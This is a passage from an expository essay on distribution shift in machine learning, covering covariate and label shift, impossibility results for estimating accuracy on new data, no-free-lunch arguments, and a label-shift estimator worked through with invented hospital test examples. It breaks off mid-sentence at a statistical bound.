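# Why no general method solves distribution shift, and what stated and tested assumptions can do instead

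## What changes when a model leaves its training data

Distribution shift is a difference between the data that developers used to train and test a machine-learning model and the data on which people later use it. For example, a hospital might install diagnostic software developed with another hospital's patient data, or a bank might score this year's loan applicants with a model fitted to applicants from five years ago. In both cases, developers measured the model's accuracy on the original data. Whether that accuracy holds on the new data depends on how the two datasets differ, which is usually unknown.

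### What a test set measures

Developers usually measure a model's error with a single collection of examples, each pairing an input $x$ (a chest X-ray, say) with a label $y$ (whether the patient has pneumonia). They shuffle the collection, train the model on one part and count its errors on the other. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (Zhang, Lipton and colleagues, 2021) treats the held-back examples as a random sample from some population, so the error rate in the sample estimates the error rate in the population. With $n$ test examples, the standard deviation of the estimate is at most $\sqrt{0.25/n}$, so 10,000 examples place the true error rate within one percentage point of the estimate with about 95% confidence. Halving the uncertainty takes four times as many examples.

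Estimating a model's error rate from held-back data requires a random sample, and shuffling the collected data before splitting it provides one only for the population the data came from. Ten million held-back X-rays from one hospital would be enough to estimate that hospital's error rate to within a few hundredths of a percentage point. But they would not reduce the uncertainty about the error rate at another hospital unless something were known or assumed about how the two hospitals are related.

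Zhang and colleagues describe a startup some of them worked with, which was developing a blood test for a disease of older men. Blood from healthy older men was hard to get, so the company collected its healthy samples from university students. A classifier could separate the two groups almost perfectly because they differed in age, hormone levels, diet and drinking habits. Testing it on a random held-out part of the data would also have given a near-perfect score, since that part would also consist of sick older men and healthy students. In a real clinic, the patients would be older men, some ill and some well, so the score would be a poor guide to the classifier's accuracy there.

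Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher at Carnegie Mellon University who co-wrote the textbook, sees the same weakness in more prominent work. He told Thomas (2023), in *Reliable deep learning in dynamic environments*, that claims of deep learning outperforming physicians typically rest on training and test data produced by randomly splitting a single population.

### Covariate shift, label shift and Y|X shift

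The source is the distribution that supplied the training data, written $p_S(x, y)$, and the target is the distribution of the data on which people will use the model, written $p_T(x, y)$. Much of the research assumes that the developer has labelled data from the source and only unlabelled data from the target. For example, when a new hospital starts using a pneumonia model, its X-rays are available on the first day, but nobody has yet established which patients have pneumonia.

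A joint distribution of inputs and labels factors in two ways:

$$p(x, y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x) = p(y)\,p(x \mid y).$$

The first version combines how common each input is with how likely each label is for that input. The second combines how common each label is with what inputs with that label look like. Each version leads to an assumption that its first factor can change while its second stays fixed. *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* (2025) calls these two assumptions the most common in the field.

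Covariate shift is the case where the distribution of the covariates, or inputs, $p(x)$, changes but $p(y \mid x)$ does not. Suppose a model trained at a clinic full of pensioners uses patients' current records to predict whether they will fall ill within a year, and a clinic beside a university adopts it. The mix of patients changes, and this is covariate shift if patients with the same record have the same risk at both clinics. In *Dataset Shift*, a lecture from an MIT course on machine learning for healthcare, Kellis uses risk prediction across patient populations as the example of this assumption and warns that the assumption usually fails there.

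In label shift, conversely, $p(y)$ changes and $p(x \mid y)$ does not. More people have flu in January than in August, but a person with flu coughs about as much in either month.

Y|X shift is any change in $p(y \mid x)$. Zhang and colleagues call it concept shift when the definitions of the labels change. They give the example of soft drinks, which Americans call by different names in different regions, so the right label for the same drink depends on the region. $p(y \mid x)$ can also change less visibly, because $x$ contains only what somebody recorded. If the records leave out smoking, and people in a second town smoke more, the same record goes with a higher risk of lung disease there, even though tobacco does the same harm in both towns.

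The categories overlap. Label shift usually changes $p(y \mid x)$ too, as Bayes' rule shows:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid y)\,p(y)}{p(x)}.$$

Suppose 80% of people with flu have a cough and 10% of people without it do. When 1% of the population has flu, someone with a cough has flu with probability 0.008/(0.008 + 0.099), or about 7%. When 20% of the population has it, the probability is 0.16/(0.16 + 0.08), or 67%. The symptoms of flu are the same in both cases, but a model that learned the first probability is badly wrong when the second applies. Label shift is therefore in most cases a Y|X shift as well, though a simple one, since the new label frequencies account for all of it. The exception is a task in which the input fully determines the label. There $p(y \mid x)$ is 0 or 1 before and after the shift, and, as Zhang and colleagues note, covariate shift and label shift can both hold.

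Real cases can be hard to classify. Zhang and colleagues describe the startup's problem as extreme covariate shift, which is right if a blood sample is enough to determine whether its donor is ill. If the sample only makes illness more or less likely, the description looks wrong, because $p(y \mid x)$ changes. In the startup's data, blood with an older man's hormone levels always came from a patient, but in a clinic much of it would come from healthy men. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) reports a more general criticism, that covariate shift alone and label shift alone are insufficient for common tasks, and studies an assumption that covers both.

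### What the data leave open

A quantity is identifiable if the available data and the stated assumptions leave only one possible value for it. If it is not identifiable, even unlimited data of the same kind would not determine it. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) considers a developer who knows the full source distribution, $p_S(x, y)$, and the distribution of the target's inputs, $p_T(x)$. It proves that an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the target is identifiable if and only if this knowledge and the assumptions together determine $p_T(y \mid x)$. The data alone never determine this conditional distribution, because every target label could be the opposite of what the source suggests without changing the unlabelled inputs.

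Covariate shift closes the gap in one step, because it sets $p_T(y \mid x)$ equal to $p_S(y \mid x)$, which the developer can learn. The target error of a classifier $f$ then becomes an average over source data:

$$\sum_{x,y} p_T(x,y)\,\mathbf{1}[f(x) \neq y] \;=\; \sum_{x,y} p_S(x,y)\,\frac{p_T(x)}{p_S(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[f(x) \neq y].$$

The ratio $p_T(x)/p_S(x)$ is the importance weight. Suppose pensioners make up 80% of patients at the first clinic and 20% at the second, nothing else about the mix of patients differs, and the model errs on 10% of pensioners and 5% of younger people. Its error at the first clinic is 9%. If covariate shift holds, the developer can predict the error at the second clinic without any labels from it. Weighting each pensioner at the first clinic by 0.25 and each younger patient by 4 gives a predicted error of 6%.

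Under label shift, the target's input distribution must be a mixture of the source's class distributions, $p_T(x) = \sum_y p_T(y)\,p_S(x \mid y)$, so one looks for the label frequencies that reproduce the observed inputs. If the classes differ enough that only one set of frequencies fits, Bayes' rule then gives $p_T(y \mid x)$. The importance weight is $p_T(y)/p_S(y)$.

Both routes also need overlap, which means that every input (for covariate shift) or label (for label shift) that occurs in the target must have positive probability in the source. Dive into Deep Learning's chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* points out that an input which occurs in the target but never in the source would need an infinite weight. The chapter illustrates covariate shift with a cat-and-dog classifier that is trained on photographs and then given cartoons. A cartoon cat is still a cat, so $p(y \mid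 x)$ may well be stable, but the photographs include no cartoons to reweight. Kellis says such cases are in general impossible even with infinite data.

An assumption that makes a quantity identifiable can still be false, and the calculation then gives the wrong answer with no sign of error. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) simulates label shift. The task was to output a set of candidate labels that contains the true label 90% of the time for every class. Calibrating each class separately, the right procedure under label shift, kept the rate near 90%, while a correction based on the ratio of input frequencies fell short of that target.

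Lipton's summary in the interview with Thomas is blunter than any of the theorems. Whenever a model moves from the hospitals that trained it to a new one, or from historical data into a changing world, the grounds for any claim about its accuracy are gone, and without further assumptions "we are simply out of luck". The next sentence is the constructive half: "under clear assumptions or with some structural knowledge of the problem, there's hope." (He mentions separately that people often train a model to predict when what they want is help with a decision, which is a further gap.)

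### What an assumption has to do

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, set three requirements for a good assumption. An expert in the subject should be able to judge whether, and how far, the assumption holds for the task at hand. It should be possible to state the assumption in precise mathematics, and it should be enough to derive a guarantee about performance. They had the impression that very few of the assumptions then in use met all three requirements.

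They call the requirements competing, and it is easy to see why. "The two hospitals treat similar patients" is a claim that a physician can judge and a mathematician cannot use. Ben-David and colleagues also discuss a distance between source and target inputs: twice the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any region on which two candidate classifiers disagree. That is exact, and one can estimate it from unlabelled data, but it is hard to imagine a physician with an opinion about it. Covariate shift falls somewhere between. A physician can say whether the same findings carry the same risk at both hospitals, at least when the findings are few and have names. For the pixels of an X-ray the question barely makes sense. (Ben-David and colleagues also prove that covariate shift does not guarantee successful learning on its own.)

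An assumption is crisp if it states what may change and what stays fixed, precisely enough for someone to derive an estimate or a guarantee from it. A crisp assumption can still be false, since experts make mistakes, and the guarantee no longer holds if the assumption fails. The fourth requirement is therefore that the assumption should be checkable, meaning that some obtainable observation would count against it. Such observations can come from unlabelled target data, a small labelled sample of the target, or knowledge of how the data was produced.

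### Checking an assumption

Label shift is open to the first kind of check. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, start from the fact that if the inputs with a given label look the same in source and target, then a fixed classifier's outputs on them must have the same distribution too. Writing $\hat y$ for the output, this gives

$$p_T(\hat y) = \sum_y p_S(\hat y \mid y)\,p_T(y).$$

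The equation gives an estimate of $p_T(y)$, but it can also show that label shift is false, because sometimes no valid probabilities solve it. Suppose a classifier flags 90% of the sick and 5% of the healthy in the source. Under label shift, it must flag between 5% and 90% of patients in the target, however common the disease is. If it flags 2% of a large target sample, label shift is false. A rate of 30% is consistent with label shift, but also with other changes, such as a new X-ray machine that makes healthy lungs look cloudy.

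Covariate shift puts no such constraint on unlabelled inputs, because it allows $p(x)$ to change in any way that preserves overlap. Unlabelled data can therefore cast doubt only on the overlap assumption. Kellis describes a common test that trains a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. If the classifier succeeds, the inputs have changed, but $p(y \mid x)$ may or may not have.

Testing whether covariate shift holds requires labels from the target. With enough labels, one could measure accuracy directly and would need no assumption, but labels are expensive, and an accuracy estimate from 100 of them has a standard deviation of up to five percentage points. *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) describes how to use a small labelled sample to test the assumption instead. Each example gets a score for how badly the model's prediction fits its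 label. The test reweights the source scores with the importance weights and compares their distribution with that of the target scores. If covariate shift holds and the weights are correct, the two distributions should differ only by chance.

The test statistic is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, multiplied by $\sqrt{mn/(m+n)}$ for $m$ source and $n$ target examples. With 10,000 source examples and 100 target examples, the multiplier is about 10. Doubling the source sample barely changes it, while quadrupling the target sample roughly doubles it, so the small number of labeled target examples limits what the test can detect.

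A large gap means that the covariate shift assumption or the weights are wrong, but it doesn't show which. Pournaderi stresses that a small gap validates neither, because some changes in $p(y \mid x)$ don't change the scores. For example, if the score records only the size of an error, a model that used to guess too low and now guesses too high by the same amounts will pass the test.

The remaining check is to ask how the records came about, which needs no statistics. Lipton and colleagues argue that label shift suits problems where the label causes the input, as diseases cause symptoms, and Zhang and colleagues recommend covariate shift where the input causes the label. Someone who knows the records' history can often tell that neither assumption fits. Kellis gives the example of the switch from ICD-9 diagnosis codes to ICD-10, which have no one-to-one translation. After the switch, the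 same disease appears under different codes, which contradicts label shift, and some of those codes never occurred before, which breaks the overlap that covariate shift needs. Asking where the healthy blood came from was likewise enough to find the startup's problem, which analysis of the held-back samples alone would not have revealed.

None of these checks can prove an assumption. Each tests something the assumption implies, but other assumptions may imply the same thing. For unlabelled data, this limit follows from the result of Garg and colleagues that target inputs cannot determine $p_T(y \mid x)$ without an assumption, which they would do if they could establish covariate shift. Causal knowledge cannot prove an assumption either. Pneumonia causes cloudy lungs, which is a good reason to expect label shift during an outbreak, but a new strain with fainter signs on the X-ray would break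 that assumption even though pneumonia would still cause the cloudiness.

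## Why no method handles every shift

A hypothetical test flags 90% of sick people and 10% of healthy people. At the source, 10% of patients are sick. Of every 1,000 patients there, the test flags 90 of the 100 who are sick and 90 of the 900 who are healthy. It therefore flags 18% of patients, and half of those are sick. Among the 820 it does not flag, 10 are sick. Its accuracy is 0.90.

A second hospital adopts the test, which flags 34% of the patients there. Nobody has yet confirmed which patients are sick, so the flags are the developer's only data from the target. At least three explanations fit these data.

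The shift may be a covariate shift, with the flag as the input. Perhaps the test is a questionnaire that picks out people who have worked with a hazardous dust, and the second hospital serves a mining town. Flagged and unflagged patients are then each as likely to be sick as before. Half of the 340 flagged patients are sick, as are about 8 of the 660 others (10/820 of them). In total, about 18% of patients are sick, and the accuracy is 0.82.

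It may instead be label shift, because the disease has spread. The test still flags 90% of the sick and 10% of the healthy, so the share of sick patients $\pi$ must satisfy

$$0.9\,\pi + 0.1\,(1-\pi) = 0.34,$$

which gives $\pi = 0.30$. The test now flags 270 sick patients and 70 healthy ones, so 79% of the flagged patients are sick, and the accuracy is still 0.90.

Alternatively, the disease may be no more common than before, and a bad batch of reagent may be reacting to something harmless. The test flags 90 of the 100 sick patients, as it did at the source, but also 250 of the 900 healthy ones. Only 26% of the flagged patients are sick, and the accuracy is 0.74. This explanation violates the assumptions of both covariate shift and label shift.

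| Explanation | Sick, per 1,000 | Flagged and sick | Flagged and healthy | Sick but not flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | 178 | 170 | 170 | 8 | 0.82 |
| Label shift | 300 | 270 | 70 | 30 | 0.90 |
| More false alarms | 100 | 90 | 250 | 10 | 0.74 |

Every row has 340 flags, so testing another million patients would measure the 34% more precisely without favouring any row over the others. But the best decision depends on which row is correct. A doctor who treats every flagged patient would treat 70 healthy people in one case and 250 in another. Other explanations are also possible. The test would still flag 34% of patients if every flagged patient were healthy and every other patient sick, and its accuracy would then be zero.

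A few labels would help a great deal. Confirmatory tests on 50 randomly chosen flagged patients would find about 25 sick under covariate shift, 40 under label shift and 13 if false alarms have risen. The standard deviation is at most 3.5, so the three are usually easy to tell apart. (Measuring accuracy would also take labels for patients without a flag, in case the test now misses more of the sick.)

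### Why no estimator of accuracy works for every shift

The previous section gave the condition that Garg and colleagues prove: the target accuracy of an arbitrary classifier is identifiable only if the data and assumptions determine $p_T(y \mid x)$. The proof is short. Suppose two versions of this conditional distribution, $p$ and $p'$, both fit everything known and differ on some inputs. Construct a classifier that outputs, on each of those inputs, whichever label is more probable under $p'$ than under $p$. With two possible labels, its error under $p$ exceeds its error under $p'$ by

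$$\sum_x p_T(x)\,\bigl|\,p(1 \mid x) - p'(1 \mid x)\,\bigr|,$$

which is greater than zero. An estimator of accuracy receives the same data in both cases and returns the same number, so it is wrong in at least one of them.

In the invented example, let $p$ be the label-shift explanation and $p'$ the covariate-shift one. Flagged patients are more likely to be sick under label shift than under covariate shift (79% against 50%), and so are the rest (4.5% against 1.2%). The constructed classifier therefore labels everyone healthy. Its error is 30% under label shift and 18% under covariate shift.

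Estimating the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier requires knowing $p_T(y \mid x)$, but for one particular classifier, the differences between $p$ and $p'$ can partly or entirely cancel. The test's own accuracy differs by only 8 percentage points between the same two explanations, because under label shift the test correctly flags more sick people but also misses more of them. One could therefore estimate a single model's accuracy without knowing $p_T(y \mid x)$, but only by assuming something about that model instead.

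No method of estimating accuracy therefore works for every kind of shift. Garg and colleagues show that this is true even if the developer knows that the shift is either covariate shift or label shift, but not which. In their example, the inputs of each of two classes follow a bell curve, and the target mixes the curves in different proportions from the source. The unlabelled inputs are consistent with both assumptions, but the importance weights for each assumption generally lead to different errors.

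The two errors can be equal, although Garg and colleagues claim that they differ for every classifier. One term in their derivation has the wrong sign. The errors are equal if the classes are equally common in the source and the classifier divides the line midway between the curves. Likewise, in the invented test, covariate shift and label shift would both have implied an accuracy of 0.90 at the target if half the patients at the source had been sick. The result still holds, because it needs only one classifier for which the errors differ. Garg and colleagues accept that it also applies to the practical estimator they propose, which must fail on some shifts.

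### When covariate shift and similar inputs are not enough

Garg and colleagues assume that the developer knows the source distribution exactly. Real developers have only finite samples, so even a true assumption may not be enough. Ben-David and colleagues study a learner that has finite samples and no target labels, and must find a classifier that does nearly as well on the target as the best one in a given class.

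Their simplest counterexample uses evenly spaced points on a line. The source consists of the odd-numbered points, all with label 0, and the target of the even-numbered points, all with label 1. The available classifiers are thresholds, which output 1 to the left of some position and 0 from there onwards. Suppose there are a thousand points of each kind. Several things then look favourable:

- Covariate shift holds, because each point has a single label that does not depend on whether it comes from the source or the target.
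- The input distributions are close. Any interval contains at most one more even point than odd points, or the reverse, so its probabilities in the source and the target differ by at most 0.001.
- For each distribution, some threshold is perfect. A threshold at the far right outputs 1 everywhere, and one at the far left outputs 0.

But the learner's training labels are all 0, and a threshold that fits them perfectly is wrong on at least 99.9% of the target.

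Overlap fails in this example, since no even point ever occurs in the source, but the difficulty can remain when overlap holds. Ben-David and colleagues make this point by giving the missing points a very small probability. If the even points together make up a billionth of the source, overlap holds and every importance weight is finite, but a sample of a million source examples will almost certainly contain no even points. The target error is then identifiable, meaning that unlimited data would determine it, but the learner is no better off.

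A better algorithm would not help either. Two possible worlds can agree on the odd points but differ on the even points, which all have label 1 in one world and label 0 in the other. The learner receives the same data in both. Whatever classifier it outputs, its target errors in the two worlds add up to 1, so in at least one of them its error is at least 1/2. Ben-David and colleagues formalize this argument and prove that covariate shift and similar inputs do not together guarantee successful learning, whatever the algorithm or sample sizes. They prove the same for covariate shift combined with the assumption that one classifier does well on both distributions.

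Dropping covariate shift and keeping the other two conditions does give a guarantee. For any classifier $h$ in the class, an earlier result states that

$$\mathrm{err}_T(h) \le \mathrm{err}_S(h) + d + \lambda,$$

where $d$ is the distance between the input distributions described in the previous section, and $\lambda$ is the smallest sum of source and target error that a single classifier in the class achieves. Unlabelled data are enough to estimate $d$, but $\lambda$ depends on the target's labels. In the two worlds above it is 0 if the even points have label 0 and nearly 1 if they have label 1. So somebody has to assume that $\lambda$ is small, although it is at least the kind of thing an expert might have a view on: is there one rule that works in both places?

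Reweighting the source data has the same weakness. In another example from Ben-David and colleagues (with numbers filled in), source inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and all target inputs lie above 0.9. The source label is 0 between 0.7 and 0.9 and 1 elsewhere. The best threshold rule for the source outputs 1 below 0.7 and 0 above it. This rule has a 10% error on the source and outputs 0 for every target input. Reweighting the source to resemble the target leaves only the examples above 0.9, which all have label 1, so the learner outputs 1 for every target input.

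Reweighting reduces the target error from 100% to zero if the target labels are 1, but raises it from zero to 100% if they are 0. The source examples and the unlabelled target inputs are the same in both cases. Covariate shift holds only when the target labels are 1, so a developer who knew that it held would know to reweight. But Ben-David and colleagues can make both cases satisfy covariate shift by interleaving source and target points above 0.9, as in the earlier example, and then knowing that it holds no longer helps the developer decide.

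### Grue and the no-free-lunch theorems

In 1946, the philosopher Nelson Goodman posed a version of the case in which every target label flips. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) starts from his example. Something is "grue" if it is green until 1 January 2030 and blue thereafter. Every emerald examined so far equally supports the hypotheses that emeralds are green and that they are grue. The two hypotheses make different predictions only for emeralds from 2030 onward, which are the target.

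Aaronson and colleagues give a modern equivalent. Suppose a neural network learns to distinguish cats from dogs in photographs whose top-left pixel is always red. Another rule gives the same answers when that pixel is red and the opposite answers when it is yellow. Both rules fit the training data, and a network can represent them about equally easily. The data therefore can't rule out the second rule, although nobody seriously expects a real network to call cats dogs because of one yellow pixel.

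The usual response is that grue is needlessly complicated, since its definition mentions a date and green's does not. Goodman replied that this depends on the language. If "bleen" means blue until 2030 and green thereafter, people who grew up with grue and bleen as their basic colour words would find green more complicated, because they would have to define it as grue until 2030 and bleen thereafter.

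The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published in the 1990s, support a similar conclusion by counting. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate them with someone who predicts each morning whether the oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how it was on previous days. Over three days there are 8 possible histories and 128 possible prediction algorithms. Each algorithm makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three, two mistakes in three, and three mistakes in one. Averaged over all histories, every algorithm is wrong half the time, including one that always predicts the opposite of what happened the day before.

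Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. On that view, choosing the model that did best on held-out data is no better justified than choosing the one that did worst. These theorems apply even without a distribution shift, since they concern inputs missing from the training data. The reasoning is the same as for the even points, because the unseen labels could be anything.

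### The objection that the world is regular

All of these results cover every world one could describe, and the actual world is much more orderly than most of those. In real hospitals, for example, a patient's diagnosis doesn't depend on whether their blood pressure is an odd number. A theorem about the average or worst case over all possible labellings mainly describes worlds in which learning is hopeless.

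Sterkenburg and Grünwald criticize Wolpert's conclusion for relying on the assumption that every history has the same probability. They argue that this assumption is unmotivated and amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. In the oatmeal example, it makes the third breakfast a coin toss whatever the first two were like. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* that real problems disproportionately produce data with short descriptions, and that neural networks are biased toward such data too. In their experiments, networks designed for images can compress data from seemingly unrelated fields, and even language models with random weights tend to generate simple sequences. Ben-David and colleagues themselves say that adaptation to new distributions clearly works in practice, in animals and people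 as well as in machines.

This is a good reason not to worry about interleaved points, but it helps much less with the invented test. A mining town, an outbreak and a bad batch of reagent are all ordinary and easy to describe, so a general preference for simple worlds gives no reason to favor one over the others. Yet the test's accuracy is 0.82, 0.90 or 0.74 depending on which one occurred.

*Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that this problem can remain even when regularity is very strong. Suppose the developer knows that the true rule is one of only three yes/no rules on an infinite set of inputs. At least two of the three must agree on any input, so some pair agrees on infinitely many inputs. A training set of any size could consist entirely of those inputs, and the developer could not use it to tell the pair apart. Yang and colleagues prove that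 some division into training and test inputs makes learning fail for some rule, however small the class of rules and however large the training set. Their standard of success is strict, because the learner must get every input right. But the result shows that the learner is missing information about how the training inputs relate to the others, which a preference for simple rules does not supply.

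It is also unclear what could justify a preference for regularity, other than its past success. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) shows that this justification has the same problem. Suppose a function takes and returns whole numbers from 0 to 18, and a learner has seen it map 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. About 288 quintillion functions fit these observations. The natural guess is $f(x) = x$, which maps 0 to 0. But $x^3 - 4x^2 - 6x + 9$, taken modulo 19, also fits all three and maps 0 to 9.

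The success of simple functions in earlier problems does not justify the natural guess in the next one. Ebtekar and colleagues treat the sequence of problems as a single large learning problem and count again. Among the sequences that match the functions revealed so far, each possible next function appears equally often. Evolution does not get around this either. Suppose a population of creatures begins with every possible function in equal numbers, and each day those that give the wrong answer die. After three days, the survivors do no better than chance on a new input on the fourth.

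Ebtekar and colleagues direct this argument at Goldblum and colleagues, and ask what the complexity is relative to. They propose a version of Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that averages the predictions of all computer programs and gives more weight to short ones. They measure length relative to the information the forecaster already has. They prove that no rival can do substantially better on any sequence of data unless its code already contains extra information about that sequence. This is probably about as much as one can hope for from a fully general method, but it does not solve distribution shift. Nobody can compute the method's predictions, and they may still be bad, in which case the guarantee is only that realistic alternatives would not have done much better. The method also assumes that the forecaster learns each outcome before predicting the next, but the second hospital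 does not learn the outcomes in this way.

A more modest response gives up on a general justification. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that the no-free-lunch theorems treat a learning algorithm as receiving only data. Many standard algorithms also require a model, meaning a set of candidate rules that somebody has to choose. Learning theory can show that such an algorithm does well relative to whichever model it is given. That is enough to prefer minimising the training error to maximising it. But no model has an absolute justification, as *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) states.

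The philosopher John Norton takes a similar view of science in general. His material theory of induction holds that facts about the subject matter justify inductive inferences, and that no universal rule does. For example, a few samples of a chemical element are enough to establish its melting point because samples of an element are alike in this respect, but a few samples of wax are not enough because "wax" covers many different mixtures. These facts rest on earlier inductions, which rest on further facts. Norton considers this regress harmless, but his critics disagree. Either way, the second hospital would do well to find out how the test works and what has changed in the town.

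### A regularity stated as a theorem

Aaronson and colleagues show how one kind of regularity can be made precise enough to prove something. Suppose each input has $n$ features, and the true rule $f$ depends on at most $k$ of them. The learner considers only rules that also use at most $k$ features, which Aaronson and colleagues call sparse. Let the number of training examples be at least

$$m = C\,\frac{d_k + k \log n}{\epsilon}\,\log\frac{1}{\delta\epsilon},$$

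where $C$ is a constant. The term $d_k$ is the VC dimension of the candidate rules on $k$ features, that is, the size of the largest set of inputs that those rules can label in every possible way. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every sparse rule $h$ that fits all the training examples has an error of at most $\epsilon$ on any target that meets one condition. The features that $f$ or $h$ uses, taken together, must have the same joint distribution in the target as in the source. All other features may change in any way at all.

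The term $k \log n$ comes from not knowing in advance which features matter. Going from 100 features to 10,000 only doubles it. The theorem holds because whether $f$ and $h$ disagree on an input depends only on the features they use. If those features have the same distribution in the source and the target, $f$ and $h$ disagree equally often in both, and ordinary learning theory limits how often they disagree in the source.

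The condition has to cover the features the model uses as well as those the true rule uses. Suppose the true label is $x_1$, and a second feature $x_2$ is 0 throughout the training data. A model that outputs $x_1$ when $x_2 = 0$ and the opposite when $x_2 = 1$ fits the training data perfectly. If $x_2$ is always 1 in the target data, the model is always wrong, even though $x_1$ has not changed.

Grue fits the same pattern. Here the two features are the date and whether a gem is an emerald or a sapphire. "Emeralds are green and sapphires are blue" uses one feature, while the grue version uses both. If $k = 1$, the grue version is not a candidate, and the date may change freely. If $k = 2$, it is a candidate and fits the data, but the theorem gives no guarantee about it, because all the training dates fall before 2030.

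Aaronson and colleagues also relax the requirement that the distributions match. It is enough that they overlap, in the sense that any event involving the relevant features with probability $p \ge \epsilon$ in the target has probability at least $rp$ in the source. The required number of examples then grows by a factor of slightly more than $1/r$. In the example where the even points make up a billionth of the source, $r$ is at most one billionth, so the theorem requires more than a billion times as many examples.

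This assumption is crisp by the standards of the previous section, but a developer can check only part of it. With unlabelled target data, the developer can compare how the features that the model uses are distributed in the source and the target. But the developer doesn't know which features the true rule uses, and the model may have missed one of them. The theorem also assumes that a single rule determines every label in both source and target, which rules out most Y|X shifts. For example, no such rule exists if the risk of lung disease depends on smoking and the records omit smoking.

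A more general version of the theorem allows arbitrary labels. Its error bound is $(\mathrm{opt} + \lambda)/r + \epsilon$, where $\mathrm{opt}$ is the lowest possible source error and $\lambda$ is the same quantity as in Ben-David and colleagues' work. The bound therefore again depends on target labels that nobody has. It can also be very loose. For the invented test, it allows an error above 50% under each of the three explanations.

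Someone also has to choose the features, and that choice affects which rules are sparse. If the basic features of gems are the date and "grueness", the grue rule is the sparse one. Aaronson and colleagues partly address this with rules that depend on a few linear combinations of the features, so that rotating the coordinates makes no difference. The number of examples needed can then grow in proportion to $n$ instead of $\log n$. Their approach does not settle Goodman's riddle, because switching from green to grue is not a linear change of coordinates. The theorem seems to make precise the assumption that the world comes with the right features, without justifying it.

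Aaronson and colleagues also used US census data from California to train models that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They varied how many of 711 columns each model used, then tested the models on data from Texas. Texas accuracy (averaged over the two income classes) peaked at 86.8% with about 102 columns and fell to 77.3% with about 702. The same two models differed by 0.1 percentage points on held-out Californians, so testing in California would not have revealed the gap in Texas. The sparser models also used columns whose individual distributions differed less between the two states. Aaronson and colleagues present the experiment as an illustration, not a check of their condition, because they didn't compare the columns' joint distributions and don't know which features the true rule uses.

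## Label shift and a diagnostic test when a disease spreads

Lipton and colleagues introduce label shift with the example of a model that predicts pneumonia from chest X-rays. Its developers train it in August on a year of data in which 0.1% of patients had pneumonia, and for several months it flags about 0.1% of patients. In January it flags 5%. Lipton and colleagues suspect that the true share of patients with pneumonia is even higher, because a model trained when the disease was rare should underestimate the probability of pneumonia in uncertain cases.

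Suppose, for example, that the model flags half of the patients with pneumonia and 0.05% of the others, and that it flags 0.1% of all patients in August. If those two error rates stay the same in January and the model flags 5% of all patients, almost 10% must have pneumonia, so counting flags would miss about half of the cases.

The two rates are likely to stay the same in an outbreak, because how pneumonia clouds a patient's lungs does not depend on how many other people have it. Developers can also cause label shift. For example, many image datasets contain equal numbers of each kind of object, but the objects are rarely equally common where people use the model.

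### Estimating how many patients are sick

Lipton and colleagues' estimator needs a classifier $f$, labelled source data that the classifier did not train on, and unlabelled target data. It starts from the equation given earlier for a fixed classifier's outputs under label shift, $p_T(\hat y) = \sum_y p_S(\hat y \mid y)\,p_T(y)$. Written with importance weights, this becomes

$$p_T(\hat y) = \sum_y p_S(\hat y, y)\,w(y), \qquad w(y) = \frac{p_T(y)}{p_S(y)}.$$

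The left side is the rate of each prediction in the target, which we can measure without labels. The numbers $p_S(\hat y, y)$ form the source confusion matrix, a table of how often each prediction occurs with each label. Only the importance weights $w(y)$ are unknown. With $k$ labels, we have $k$ equations in $k$ unknowns, which we can solve by inverting the matrix.

Take the invented test that flags 90% of the sick and 10% of the healthy, at a source where 10% of patients are sick. When it flags 34% of patients at the second hospital, the equations are

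$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.09 & 0.09 \\ 0.01 & 0.81 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} w(\text{sick}) \\ w(\text{healthy}) \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.34 \\ 0.66 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The solution is $w(\text{sick}) = 3$ and $w(\text{healthy}) \approx 0.78$. Sick patients are three times as common as at the source, so the prevalence is 30%, as before.

The developer can use the weights to correct a classifier. Lipton and colleagues retrain it on the source data, counting each sick patient three times and each healthy patient 0.78 times. Sampling error can make an estimated weight negative, which would reward the classifier for mistakes, so they replace negative weights with zero. If the classifier outputs probabilities, it is quicker to multiply each class's probability by that class's weight and rescale the results to add up to 1. A 30% chance of being sick at the source then becomes 62% at the target,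 so a doctor who treats anyone above 50% would now treat this patient.

The method has three conditions:

- Label shift holds.
- Overlap holds for the labels. A disease that is new to the second hospital and absent from the source data would violate this.
- The confusion matrix is invertible. For a yes-or-no test, this only means that it flags the sick and the healthy at different rates.

The third condition can be checked with source data alone, but the other two are assumptions about the target. The classifier does not need to be accurate. A test that flagged 10% of the sick and 90% of the healthy would work as well as one that flagged 90% of the sick and 10% of the healthy, because every result could be reversed.

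A classifier that barely separates the labels makes the estimate less precise. For a yes-or-no test, the estimated prevalence is the overall flag rate minus the false-alarm rate, divided by the difference between the flag rates for sick and healthy people. A one-percentage-point error in the overall flag rate becomes an error of 1.25 points in the prevalence for the invented test, but 5 points for a test that flags 60% of the sick and 40% of the healthy. *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* (2022) makes the same point about small errors in the confusion matrix.

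Lipton and colleagues prove a general bound for $n$ source and $m$ target examples. With high probability,

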